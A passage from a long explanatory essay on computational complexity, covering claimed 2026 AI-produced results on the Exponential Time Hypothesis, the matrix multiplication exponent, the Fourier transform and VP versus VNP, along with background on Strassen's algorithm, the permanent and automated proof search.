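Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to organise an independent review of OpenAI's proof. Enter.co reports that they asked for all the raw data and wrote that their participation should not count as certification. OpenAI agreed to publish the data and pay for a conference. Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Sztuczna inteligencja dokonuje odkryć. Jak ułożyć współpracę między AI a akademią?* reports that the reviewers work unpaid, sign no confidentiality agreements and publish their own conclusions. OpenAI also gave $5 million to the Simons Foundation for workshops and similar work on AI-generated results.

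A day before the announcement, a panel of mathematicians advising OpenAI recommended that AI companies not choose particular people for early access, partly because this creates unequal access and lets a company benefit from the reviewers' reputations. That concern seems fair, although the organisers' statement about certification partly addresses it.

The three organisers reacted differently. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Williams, who had long doubted ETH, felt vindicated. Paturi was surprised but said that the research built around ETH would not disappear. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human to find the proof and explain the thinking behind it, and he worried that people might end up mainly checking what AI discovers.

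Lean makes an error in the proof much less likely, but someone still has to check that the statement Lean verified is the one the paper claims. Szeider made this point to the press and said he expected the proof to survive. A post on Computational Complexity says it is safe to assume that ETH is false, but notes that its author had not verified the proof. Some technical papers are more careful. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, from November, still refers to the "reported" algorithms.

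On 7 November a news headline read *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026). Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still called both results claims on 3 December. Even without a verdict from the expert review, ETH is very likely false, because two separate papers come with Lean files and specialists have produced simpler proofs.

### Which lower bounds lose their support

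Researchers had used ETH to prove hundreds of conditional lower bounds, which say that if ETH is true, no algorithm can solve a given problem faster than a certain speed. Daniel Lokshtanov, who works on such bounds, called the refutation "a giant bomb dropped into the middle of the field", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz*. But a lower bound may still be true even if its proof no longer holds, so each one must be checked separately.

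The new algorithms would make the old bound false for some problems, such as Vertex Cover, which asks for the smallest set of points that includes at least one end of every link in a network. If ETH is true, Vertex Cover has no subexponential algorithm. The problem can be translated into 3-SAT by giving each point a variable that is true if the point belongs to the set. Each link becomes a condition on its two ends, and a circuit that counts the chosen points adds variables only in proportion to the number of points. A subexponential method for 3-SAT therefore gives one for Vertex Cover, as *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes.

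The translation works less well when the chosen points must also form a connected network. The obvious method records each point's predecessor in a tree. Each record takes about log n bits, so the translation needs on the order of n log n variables. The new bound then has an exponent larger than n, which is worse than trying all 2ⁿ sets of points. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* reports no subexponential algorithm for the connected problems it studies. For one such problem, connected domination, *Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set* (2026) cites an October manuscript that claims a randomised method that avoids this difficulty.

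For k×k Clique, by contrast, the old lower bound is no longer proved, but it isn't refuted either. The input has k rows of k points, and the task is to choose one point from each row so that all the chosen points are linked to one another. There are kᵏ choices, or 2^(k log k). ETH implied that no algorithm could reduce this exponent by more than a constant factor. A choice among k points can encode about log k bits, so k rows can encode a 3-SAT input of size about k log k. An algorithm that solved k×k Clique in 2^(ck) steps would therefore solve 3-SAT inputs of size s in roughly 2^(c·s/log s) steps, which ETH rules out.

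ETH ruled that out. Without ETH, such a clique algorithm might exist, but the OpenAI and Anthropic methods don't supply one, because s/√(log s) is larger than s/log s. For k = 1,000, the difference is between 10³⁰⁰⁰ choices and about 10³⁰¹ steps if c = 1. Szeider has proposed keeping the old bound as a separate hypothesis.

Most of the other bounds survive in a slightly weaker form. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990, nine years before ETH. SH is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above 0. It rules out 2^(n^0.99) steps, for example. The new algorithms don't contradict SH, because the n/√(log n) in their exponent eventually exceeds n^0.99 and every other such power.

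Nearly every reduction that worked with ETH still works under SH, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. For the shortest tour through n points in a plane, ETH ruled out any method whose exponent grows more slowly than √n, and SH still rules out a running time of 2^(n^0.49). Brunner and colleagues contrast this with WIRED, which called decades of research "irrelevant" in a headline. But the loss in the exponent hides logarithmic factors, so SH can't recover the bound for k×k Clique.

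Faster algorithms can also lead to proofs that other problems are hard. Williams showed years ago that solving certain circuit problems faster than exhaustive search implies limits on what those circuits can compute. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) uses the new counting algorithms in this way to derive lower bounds for more types of circuit.

### SETH and what remains standing

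If the claimed bound holds for every fixed k, SETH is false too, because every δₖ is 0 and the sequence can't approach 1. A related conjecture about conditions of unlimited length remains open. Under this conjecture, no algorithm solves SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps, times a polynomial in the number of conditions, for any fixed ε above 0. The new method doesn't refute it because the exponent in Anthropic's bound contains a factor of k², which cancels the saving once k grows to about the fourth root of log n.

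3-SAT remains NP-complete, and neither company claims a polynomial algorithm for it. Every proof that a problem is NP-hard is unaffected, including the ones about Rubik's Cube and the travelling salesman problem. According to Tamindir, Williams asked OpenAI early on whether the result affected encryption, and the company said it had checked and was reasonably confident that the result broke nothing.

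### Using hardness conjectures to predict a cleverer solver

In September 2026, someone might have cited ETH to predict that no intelligence, however great, would find a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT. If the proofs hold, that prediction failed within two months. The new papers give no reason to doubt another prediction someone might have based on ETH, that no machine could solve every 3-SAT input with 10,000 variables.

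The first prediction was fragile because ETH fails if any method divides the exponent by a factor that grows without limit, however slowly. The factor √(log₂ n) is only about 10 at n = 10³⁰. SH allows faster methods than ETH does, and P ≠ NP allows faster ones still. Brunner and colleagues already list weaker conjectures to fall back on if SH fails too. The first of these would rule out only quasi-polynomial methods, such as one that takes n^(log₂ n) steps.

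The evidence for ETH was also weaker than its popularity suggested. Hundreds of papers assumed it, but assuming a conjecture doesn't test it. Work on faster 3-SAT algorithms had mostly refined two kinds of randomised search, so its slow progress was better evidence of those methods' limits than of the problem's difficulty. Williams had publicly doubted ETH long before the announcement. A forecaster who knew nothing about AI could reasonably have considered ETH less likely than P ≠ NP.

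One refutation doesn't show that hardness conjectures in general are unreliable. A company has much more reason to announce that its model refuted a famous conjecture than that it tried and failed, so we can't tell from the public record how often such attempts succeed. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that in November both companies also claimed to have proved a hardness conjecture, VP ≠ VNP.

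It makes sense to base a prediction about a cleverer solver on the weakest conjecture that still supports it. Even then, a better algorithm with small constants could raise the figure of 1,000 variables without contradicting ETH, SH or P ≠ NP.

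## Matrix multiplication, the determinant and the permanent

The cancellation behind the new 3-SAT algorithms goes back to 1969, when Volker Strassen found a faster way to multiply matrices. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The textbook method for multiplying two n×n matrices pairs each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplies the entries in matching positions and adds the n products. There are n² pairs, so the method takes n³ multiplications.

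If the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d) and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h), the entries of the product are ae + bg, af + bh, ce + dg and cf + dh. Computing them directly takes eight multiplications. Strassen needed only seven:

1. m₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
2. m₂ = (c + d)e
3. m₃ = a(f − h)
4. m₄ = d(g − e)
5. m₅ = (a + b)h
6. m₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
7. m₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

Additions and subtractions then give the four entries:

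| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ | m₃ + m₅ |
| Bottom | m₂ + m₄ | m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ |

The top right entry is the easiest to check. It is m₃ + m₅ = (af − ah) + (ah + bh), which simplifies to af + bh because the ah terms cancel.

The saving of one multiplication in eight compounds when the formulas are applied repeatedly. They never swap the order of two factors, so they also work when the entries are themselves matrices. A program can cut two large matrices into quarters, multiply them using seven half-size multiplications, and do each of those the same way. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, ten rounds of halving reach single numbers, and the total is 7¹⁰ (about 282 million) multiplications instead of 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion). For n × n matrices, the count is 7^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807. The number of additions grows at the same rate. Dumas and Pan (2016)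 note that Strassen's result was a surprise and had immediate applications in linear algebra and computer science.

### Finding triangles by subtraction

Matrix multiplication can find three people in a network who are all friends with one another. Among 10,000 people there are about 1.7 × 10¹¹ groups of three to check. Instead of checking each group, a program can make a 10,000×10,000 matrix with a 1 for each pair of friends and a 0 for every other pair, and multiply it by itself. Each entry of the result is the number of friends two people share. The network contains three mutual friends exactly when the entry for some pair of friends is above zero.

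Since the question is only whether a common friend exists, the matrices can hold true and false instead of numbers, with "and" replacing multiplication and "or" replacing addition. But "or" can't be undone, so Strassen's subtractions have no meaning there. Theorists conjecture that no combinatorial algorithm multiplies true/false matrices in n^(3−ε) steps for any fixed ε above 0. The best one, published by Amir Abboud and colleagues in 2023, improves on n^3 steps by a factor that grows more slowly than every fixed power of n. Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams proved in 2010 that a substantially faster combinatorial method for finding triangles would also give one for multiplying true/false matrices, so if the conjecture holds, neither exists.

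Algebraic methods overcome this obstacle by representing true and false as the numbers 1 and 0. Strassen's method then produces intermediate values such as −1, which have no meaning as statements about friends, but the final counts are correct.

"Combinatorial" has no agreed definition, so nobody could prove the conjecture as it stands. It describes a limit of one style of method, and Strassen had found a way to avoid that limit before anyone stated the conjecture.

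The same shortcut speeds up some exponential searches. In 2004, Ryan Williams applied it to the NP-hard problem of satisfying as many conditions as possible when each involves at most two of n variables. He split the variables into three equal groups and represented each group's 2^(n/3) possible settings as points. He linked two points from different groups if their settings satisfied a chosen number of conditions, so that a triangle gives a complete assignment. If multiplying two N × N matrices takes about N^ω steps, the search takes about 2^(ωn/3) steps, which is 2^(0.75n) for ω = 2.25. The three tables in the earlier 3-SAT example use the same idea.

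### How the exponent fell to 2.25

The matrix multiplication exponent, written ω, is the smallest exponent that algorithms can get arbitrarily close to when the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices is written as a power of n. The table ignores constant factors, which are enormous for the later methods.

| Method | Exponent | Steps for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 3 | 10¹² |
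| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Strassen's laser method, 1987 | 2.479 | 8.2 × 10⁹ |
| Coppersmith and Winograd, 1990 | 2.3755 | 3.2 × 10⁹ |
| Best published before OpenAI's papers | 2.3712 | 3.1 × 10⁹ |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 10⁹ |
| Writing down the answer | 2 | 10⁸ |

Much of the progress after 1969 came from formulas that are only approximately right. Suppose a program needs the q sums x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀, for i from 1 to q. Computing them directly takes 2q multiplications. The program can instead multiply x₀ + λxᵢ by y₀ + λyᵢ for each i, for a tiny number λ, then subtract x₀y₀ and divide by λ. The result is x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀ + λxᵢyᵢ, and the last term vanishes as λ approaches 0. This takes only q + 1 multiplications, and theorists can turn such approximations into exact algorithms with the same exponent.

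*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) explains why this construction looked promising but fell short. (A tensor here is a three-dimensional table that records which products contribute to which outputs.) The q sums resemble the product of a 1×2 matrix and a 2×q matrix, and if they were such a product, ω would be below 2.322. The first terms all contain x₀, as they should if x₀ is an entry of the 1×2 matrix, but in the second terms xᵢ varies and y₀ stays the same. Strassen's laser method works despite this mismatch. It nests many copies of the construction inside one another and extracts many separate, smaller matrix products, which gave a bound of 2.479 on ω.

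Coppersmith and Winograd applied a stronger version of the method to a different construction. More than three decades of refinements then lowered the bound on the exponent only in the third decimal place. In 2015 Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall proved that a broad class of such refinements cannot bring it below 2.3078.

OpenAI got below that figure in October 2026 with three preprints, the last of which reached 2.25. Li calls the key step the untwisting lemma. The lemma lets many products of the same shape with shared outputs count as one larger product, even if their roles don't match, provided enough copies are nested. The proof attaches a polynomial multiplication to the construction and assigns each product its own degree. It then gives every term a power of λ chosen so that only the wanted terms remain as λ approaches 0. Attaching the polynomials at most doubles the computation required,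 and nesting makes that factor negligible. Applying the lemma to Strassen's 1987 construction, with no other changes, gives 2.322.

To get to 2.25, OpenAI started from polynomial multiplication. Directly multiplying two polynomials with ten coefficients each takes a hundred products of coefficients. Alternatively, you can evaluate both polynomials at 19 points, multiply the two values at each point, and reconstruct the answer from the results. That takes 19 multiplications, not counting the multiplications by fixed constants used in evaluation and reconstruction.

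This upper bound looks secure. On 22 October, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) gave their own version of the proof in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*. Their version works in every field (a number system with the four basic operations). They also show that multiplying an n²×n matrix by an n×n² matrix takes barely more than n⁴ steps, which is the number of entries in the answer, and prove that no combination of OpenAI's ingredients gives an exponent below 2.25.

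Two earlier AI systems, both from Google DeepMind, had worked on small matrices. Two rounds of Strassen's method multiply 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications. In 2022 AlphaTensor, which treated the choice of products as a game, found a method that needs 47 in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes changes to programs and keeps the ones that score well, found a method that needs 48 for complex numbers. Repeating a 48-multiplication method on larger matrices gives an exponent of 2.79. Theorists had already reached lower exponents than either system's method gives.

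### The claim that 2.25 is the limit

Many researchers hoped that ω would turn out to be 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) attributes opinions on this to people's sense of how the world should be. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a preprint claiming that ω is exactly 2.25.

The claim concerns formal arithmetic circuits, which treat the matrix entries as variables and must compute every entry of the product exactly, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a Russian news report, any such circuit needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses. For 4×4 matrices the minimum is 12, far below the 48 that AlphaEvolve used, so the bound is informative only for large n. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че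 е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици* adds that approximate formulas of the λ type need at least n^(9/4) multiplications.

The proof uses a problem about lists, as Kasanmascheff describes in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. A circuit can check a list for repeated items by sorting it and comparing neighbours. If ω were below 2.25, the same identities that multiply matrices quickly would let many of these circuits be compressed into one. Repeated compression would make them smaller than a lower bound the paper proves for the same task, which is a contradiction.

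OpenAI has published a Lean proof of the exponent. The Russian report and Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică veche* say it covers only circuits without division. Kasanmascheff's later article says it now covers division too, though not the bound of n^(9/4)/2 for each n. Carlos Toledo organised an AI-assisted audit in which three proof checkers accepted the version without division. By 26 November, however, no outside mathematician had published an assessment of the lower-bound proof. OpenAI calls its manuscripts raw research output and warns that some may contain problems.

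In September 2026, Zhi-Wei Sun claimed in a preprint that ω is 2 over every field, which contradicts OpenAI's result. The error is more likely in Sun's construction, because a mistake in OpenAI's result would have to be in how the Lean statement describes the problem.

If the lower bound holds, it applies to a superintelligence as much as to anyone else. But it doesn't limit how fast a program can find triangles, since the program only has to be correct for matrices of zeros and ones and doesn't have to compute the product.

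These results have almost no practical value for now. The 2.25 method seems unlikely to transform the training of AI systems, although Root.cz suggests that faster multiplication could. Some software uses Strassen's 1969 algorithm for large matrices, but the methods with lower exponents save work only on matrices far larger than any that people multiply. The new lower bound doesn't speed up any computation.

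### A faster Fourier transform

OpenAI made a similar pair of claims about the Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its frequencies. From N samples of a sound, for example, it computes N different weighted sums of all the samples. Direct calculation takes about N² steps. The fast Fourier transform, which became widely known in 1965, reuses intermediate sums across frequencies and takes about N log N steps.

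OpenAI's circuits are linear, meaning that each gate multiplies two available values by chosen constants and adds the results. According to Kasanmascheff, the new method gets arbitrarily close to N times the square root of log N, and the preprint proves that no linear circuit can beat that by more than a constant factor. The lower bound also holds on average when a circuit processes many signals together. OpenAI has formalised both bounds in Lean.

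The method saves computation by predicting many outputs from shared sums and then correcting the errors, so the final answer is exact. A circuit with too few gates could only compute a table of weights that splits into two simple parts, one with few nonzero entries and one that depends on few independent combinations of the inputs. OpenAI's proof establishes the lower bound by showing that the Fourier table doesn't split this way.

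Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that N log N is the best possible growth in a model where all the constants stay below a fixed size. His theorem does not apply to the new circuits because their constants may grow with N.

For a million samples, log₂ N is about 20 and its square root about 4.5. Even if the hidden constants were equal, the new method would be only about four and a half times faster, and the extra work of prediction and correction probably outweighs that gain. Root.cz lists mobile communications, radar and magnetic resonance imaging as possible uses, but says everything depends on how efficient implementations turn out to be.

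### Two sums that differ only in signs

The determinant and the permanent of an n×n matrix are both sums of products, where each product takes one entry from every row and every column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc. For n = 30, each sum has 30!, or about 2.7 × 10³², products.

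Even so, a computer can find the determinant of a 30×30 matrix almost instantly. If two rows are identical, the products come in equal pairs with opposite signs, so the determinant is 0. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another therefore doesn't change the determinant. Gaussian elimination uses such subtractions to turn every entry below the diagonal into 0, and the determinant is then the product of the diagonal entries. This takes about n³/3 multiplications, or 9,000 for n = 30.

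The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has determinant 4 − 6 = −2 and permanent 4 + 6 = 10. Subtracting three times the first row from the second gives rows (1, 2) and (0, −2). The determinant is still −2, but the permanent changes from 10 to −2, because the products introduced by the subtraction cancel in the determinant but add up in the permanent. Elimination therefore doesn't help compute the permanent.

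The best general shortcut for the permanent comes from Herbert Ryser, who published it in 1963. For the 2×2 matrix with entries a, b, c and d it is

(a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd = ad + bc.

In general, the method takes every set of columns, adds up each row's entries in those columns and multiplies the n row sums. It adds the result to the total if the number of columns left out is even and subtracts it if the number is odd. All the products that use a column twice cancel. For n = 30 there are about 1.07 billion sets of columns with about 30 multiplications each, so the calculation takes tens of billions of steps. That's about 10²² times fewer steps than there are products in the permanent, but the running time is still exponential.

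If a matrix has a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere, its permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. Finding one such assignment takes polynomial time. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting them all is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT input.

### VP and VNP

In the same year, Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no shortcut comparable to elimination. He worked with arithmetic circuits, which start from variables and constants and use gates that each add or multiply two earlier results. The class VP contains the families of polynomials, with one polynomial for each n, whose degree and smallest circuit size grow at most polynomially in n. The determinant is in VP.

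VNP contains the polynomial families formed by taking a family in VP and summing it over all settings of some of its variables to 0 or 1. Ryser's formula has this form. Let eⱼ be 1 if column j is in the chosen set and 0 if it isn't. The product of the factors 2eⱼ − 1 gives the sign. The rest is the product of the row sums, where each entry in column j is multiplied by eⱼ before its row is added up. The expression inside the sum has a small circuit, so the permanent is in VNP, but computing the sum directly means adding 2ⁿ terms.

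The two classes correspond roughly to P and NP, and the permanent plays the role of 3-SAT. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) explains that every polynomial in VNP is the permanent of some matrix, at most polynomially larger, whose entries are variables and constants. This fails only in fields where 1 + 1 = 0, because plus and minus are the same there, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. For those fields, theorists use the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial, which keeps only the products that trace a single closed tour through all n points.

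For decades, the best lower bound theorists had for unrestricted circuits was only on the order of n log n, proved in 1983. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Certain Problems Are Truly Hard* (2022) reports that in 2021 Limaye, Srinivasan and Tavenas proved that, for certain problems, circuits with a fixed number of alternating layers of additions and multiplications must be larger than any polynomial. Later work extended the result to every field. The result also applies to the permanent, but it doesn't rule out a small circuit with more layers.

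### The proofs of 23 November 2026

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP and VNP differ. РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that Anthropic's appeared about six hours earlier and that the two approaches differ. Both companies credit their proofs to internal models. Root.cz says that many of the autumn's results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, the objects that Strassen and his successors studied for matrix multiplication.

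Anthropic's paper, *VP ≠ VNP over every field*, is about 70 pages long. According to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*, it proves that the number of operations needed for the permanent grows faster than every polynomial, and that the same is true of the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial over every field. The bounds also cover circuits that only approach the polynomial as a parameter like λ goes to 0. This is important because such approximations can save many operations in matrix multiplication.

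The paper comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean, which three independently written checkers have accepted. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, "No human mathematician has checked the proof." OpenAI's paper, *VP and VNP are different*, also has a Lean proof. Someone still has to confirm that the Lean statements match the usual definitions of VP and VNP. These definitions are short, so serious errors seem unlikely, but news reports from the days after the release mention no completed review by outside experts.

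If the proofs are right, no solver will ever find a polynomial-size arithmetic circuit for the permanent. Unlike the conditional lower bounds in the previous section, this limit doesn't rest on a conjecture. The argument against superintelligence depends on limits of this kind.

However, a gate count can grow faster than every polynomial without growing exponentially. By itself, the limit would allow a circuit with n^(log₂ n) gates, which is about 18 million for n = 30 and far fewer than Ryser's formula needs. The proofs also don't rule out efficient estimates. In 2001 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that gets within any fixed percentage of the permanent when no entry is negative.

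The permanent is also easy to compute for some special matrices. For example, the number of ways to cover a chessboard with dominoes, 12,988,816, is the permanent of a 32×32 matrix that records which white squares touch which black ones. In 1961, Pieter Kasteleyn discovered that, because the links between touching squares don't cross, changing the signs of some entries gives a matrix whose determinant has the same absolute value as the original permanent. This replaces an impractically long sum with a routine calculation.

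### Why P ≠ NP doesn't follow

An arithmetic circuit has to produce the right polynomial, while an ordinary program only has to give the right answers on the inputs it is given. The polynomials x² and x are different, but they are equal when x is 0 or 1, so a program that works only with zeros and ones can treat them as the same. A program can also look at individual digits, compare numbers and choose its next step based on the result, which an arithmetic circuit can't do. So a fast program for the permanent of a 0/1 matrix could exist even if no small arithmetic circuit does.

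The implication is known only in the other direction. Peter Bürgisser showed in 2000 that if VP equalled VNP, the versions of P and NP defined by circuits would also be equal. (For ordinary numbers, his proof assumes a generalisation of the Riemann hypothesis.) Anyone who believed that those versions differ therefore already had good reason to believe Valiant's conjecture. Its proof shouldn't make P ≠ NP seem much more likely, but it could make a proof of P ≠ NP seem closer.

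A proof of P ≠ NP through circuits would have to use Boolean circuits, whose gates combine true and false values. Any program that runs in polynomial time can be rewritten as Boolean circuits of polynomial size, one for each input length, so a proof that 3-SAT needs circuits of more than polynomial size would show that P ≠ NP. Before this autumn, the best lower bound for any explicitly described problem in NP was about 3.1n gates on inputs of n bits, when a gate may combine two inputs in any way.

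Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in 1994 that many lower-bound proofs work by finding a property that most functions have, that is easy to test, and that no function with a small circuit has. Such a property would distinguish random functions from the pseudorandom ones that cryptographers build with small circuits. If strong pseudorandom functions exist, no proof of this kind can separate P from NP. A successful proof would then have to use something more specific about the hard problem.

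OpenAI's matrix multiplication paper may contain progress on Boolean circuits that the company didn't announce. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Ryan Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed it while reading the part about repeated items in a list. By their analysis, the proof shows that checking a list of n items for repeats takes at least n(log n)^a gates for some constant a above 0. That would be the first faster-than-linear lower bound for general Boolean circuits on a problem of this kind. Williams says the question had been "almost a black hole for research" since the early 1970s. A separate preprint of 4 December states the bound on its own but hasn't been peer-reviewed.

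This is still far from proving P ≠ NP. Checking for repeats is in P, since sorting does it with only slightly more than n gates, so the bound for this problem can't grow much further. The result is interesting because the method works at all for unrestricted Boolean circuits.

### What experts now expect

According to Root.cz, Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog in late November that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. He was reacting to several results, including the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Kasanmascheff reports that what surprised Aaronson most about the matrix result was that anyone could prove an exponent above 2 at all. According to *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, it may take years to understand the new proofs fully, even though software has checked them.

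РБК-Україна quotes Tom Gur of Cambridge calling the progress "unprecedented". Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks the VP and VNP proofs may bring researchers closer to settling P versus NP, but that settling it will probably take new approaches.

Twyman, in *Another AI Breakthrough*, reports that after the ETH announcement Williams said computer scientists should give more weight to the possibility that P equals NP, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that P probably still doesn't equal NP. Twyman takes this from a summary written by Claude, so it is weak evidence of Williams's exact words, but it fits Williams's long-standing doubts about ETH. Williams's reported view doesn't contradict Aaronson, who was talking about how soon a proof might come. The refutation of ETH is some evidence for P = NP, because it shows that theorists had underestimated algorithms for 3-SAT. It isn't strong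 evidence, because the new running time is still much closer to exponential than to polynomial.

*Respect the P v NP Problem*, a blog post written before these results, predicts that neither people nor machines, alone or together, will settle P versus NP in its author's lifetime. It points out that for every AI proof there are hundreds of problems on which AI has made no progress. That is still a good reason for caution, but the prediction now looks too confident, because Valiant's conjecture, one of the natural steps toward P ≠ NP, seems to have been settled within months of the post. The Boolean bound would be more direct evidence against the prediction if it survives review and someone can extend its method to a problem outside P.

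## Finding mathematical proofs

P versus NP is partly a question about mathematics itself, because finding a proof is a search problem. Lean can check a formally written proof quickly, so a computer could in principle find proofs by checking every string of symbols in order of length. With 50 symbols to choose from, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of length 1,000.

Finding a proof becomes a yes-or-no problem if we fix a system of axioms and rules and ask whether a given statement has a proof of at most n symbols. This problem is in NP if the input gives n in unary, as a row of n marks, because the proof is then no longer than the input and a program can check it in polynomial time. In decimal notation, 10²⁰ takes 21 digits to write, but a proof of that length has 10²⁰ symbols, and the time needed to read such a proof grows exponentially with the number of digits in n.

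The problem is also NP-hard, because 3-SAT translates into it. A list of conditions becomes the statement "some choice of values satisfies all of these". If such a choice exists, writing it down and checking each condition gives a proof whose length is at most a fixed polynomial in the length of the list. We set n to the value of that polynomial. If no such choice exists, the statement is false, and a system that proves only true statements has no proof of it.

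Kurt Gödel raised this question in a letter to John von Neumann in March 1956, fifteen years before anyone defined NP-completeness. He asked how fast the running time of the best possible machine must grow with n, the length of the proof it is looking for. If it grew only like n or n², he wrote, machines could completely replace the mathematician's thinking on yes-or-no questions. Mathematicians would choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, it would be pointless to think further about the problem.

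Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that, without the limit on length, no algorithm can decide which statements have proofs. Some short theorems have only enormous proofs. Consider the statement "this statement has no proof of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols", written formally in a system that proves only true statements. If it had such a proof, it would be false, so it has none and is true. The system can prove it by ruling out all the shorter proofs one by one, but any proof needs at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, too many for even a superintelligence to write down. A superintelligence could still show that the statement is true by arguing from outside the system, as this paragraph does, which amounts to using stronger axioms.

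### One case by search, every case by argument

In the 1930s Paul Erdős considered sums of terms from an infinite sequence of +1s and −1s. Each sum adds the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on, for some step d, and stops after finitely many terms. Erdős conjectured that for every sequence and every number C, at least one of these sums is greater than C in absolute value.

For C = 1 a person can prove it in a few lines. Suppose a sequence keeps all its sums between −1 and 1, and starts with +1. A sum of two terms, or of any even number of terms, must then be 0. So the terms at positions d and 2d have opposite signs, and so do those at 3d and 4d, and so on. This fixes the first twelve terms:

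| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | + | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | − | + | + | − |

But with d = 3, positions 9 and 12 must also have opposite signs, and both are negative. Starting with −1 reverses every sign and leads to the same contradiction, so no such sequence has twelve terms.

For C = 2, the same kind of reasoning involves far too many cases to work through by hand. In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa used a SAT solver instead. The solver found a sequence of 1,160 terms that keeps every sum between −2 and 2, and produced a 13-gigabyte proof that no sequence of 1,161 terms does.

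Terence Tao proved the conjecture for every C in 2015, in a paper of about thirty pages. He used a reduction developed by an online collaboration of mathematicians, along with recent results by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł on sequences in which the term at position ab is the product of the terms at a and b. Running the solver for longer could not have proved this, because each C is a separate input and there are infinitely many. Tao's argument doesn't, however, give the exact figure of 1,161.

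The only known proof that settles the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem came from a solver. The problem is whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Their formula had 3,745 variables, which allow about 10¹¹²⁷ colourings. The solver ran for two days on 800 cores, or about four processor-years, and produced a 200-terabyte proof. Heule and Kullmann suspect that the result is an "alien truth", a statement that people can easily make but that has no proof short enough for them to read.

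### The argument that proofs would stay hard to find

Myhrvold is right that mathematics as a whole will always contain problems too hard for computers, by the theorem of Church and Turing. But people face the same problems, and his claim doesn't identify any famous question as one of them.

Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artifical Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, make a more careful argument. Slightly condensed, it has three premises:

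1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the complexity of deciding which statements have proofs is an accurate measure of how hard that is.
2. For the systems that mathematicians use, this complexity is very high.
3. No computer that we can build and use can solve arbitrary cases of a problem that complex.

They conclude that AI will not make it substantially easier to settle open questions, which are hard for computers and people for essentially the same reason.

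Premise 2 has strong support, even for very limited parts of mathematics. An algorithm can decide whether any statement about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication is true. But Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that every such algorithm needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statement of each large enough length n, where c is a positive constant. Once cn reaches 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ steps. Unlike the lower bounds for 3-SAT, this one doesn't depend on a conjecture.

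Dean and Naibo then look at three successes that might seem to refute them. The first is the Pythagorean triples proof. The second is the Robbins conjecture, a question from the 1930s about the axioms for "and", "or" and "not", which William McCune's theorem prover settled in 1996. The successful run took eight days, after several weeks of failed runs with other settings, and produced a 13-line derivation. The third is FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote short programs that build large sets of grid points with no three in a line. After about 2.5 million rounds, it raised the record in eight dimensions from 496 points to 512.

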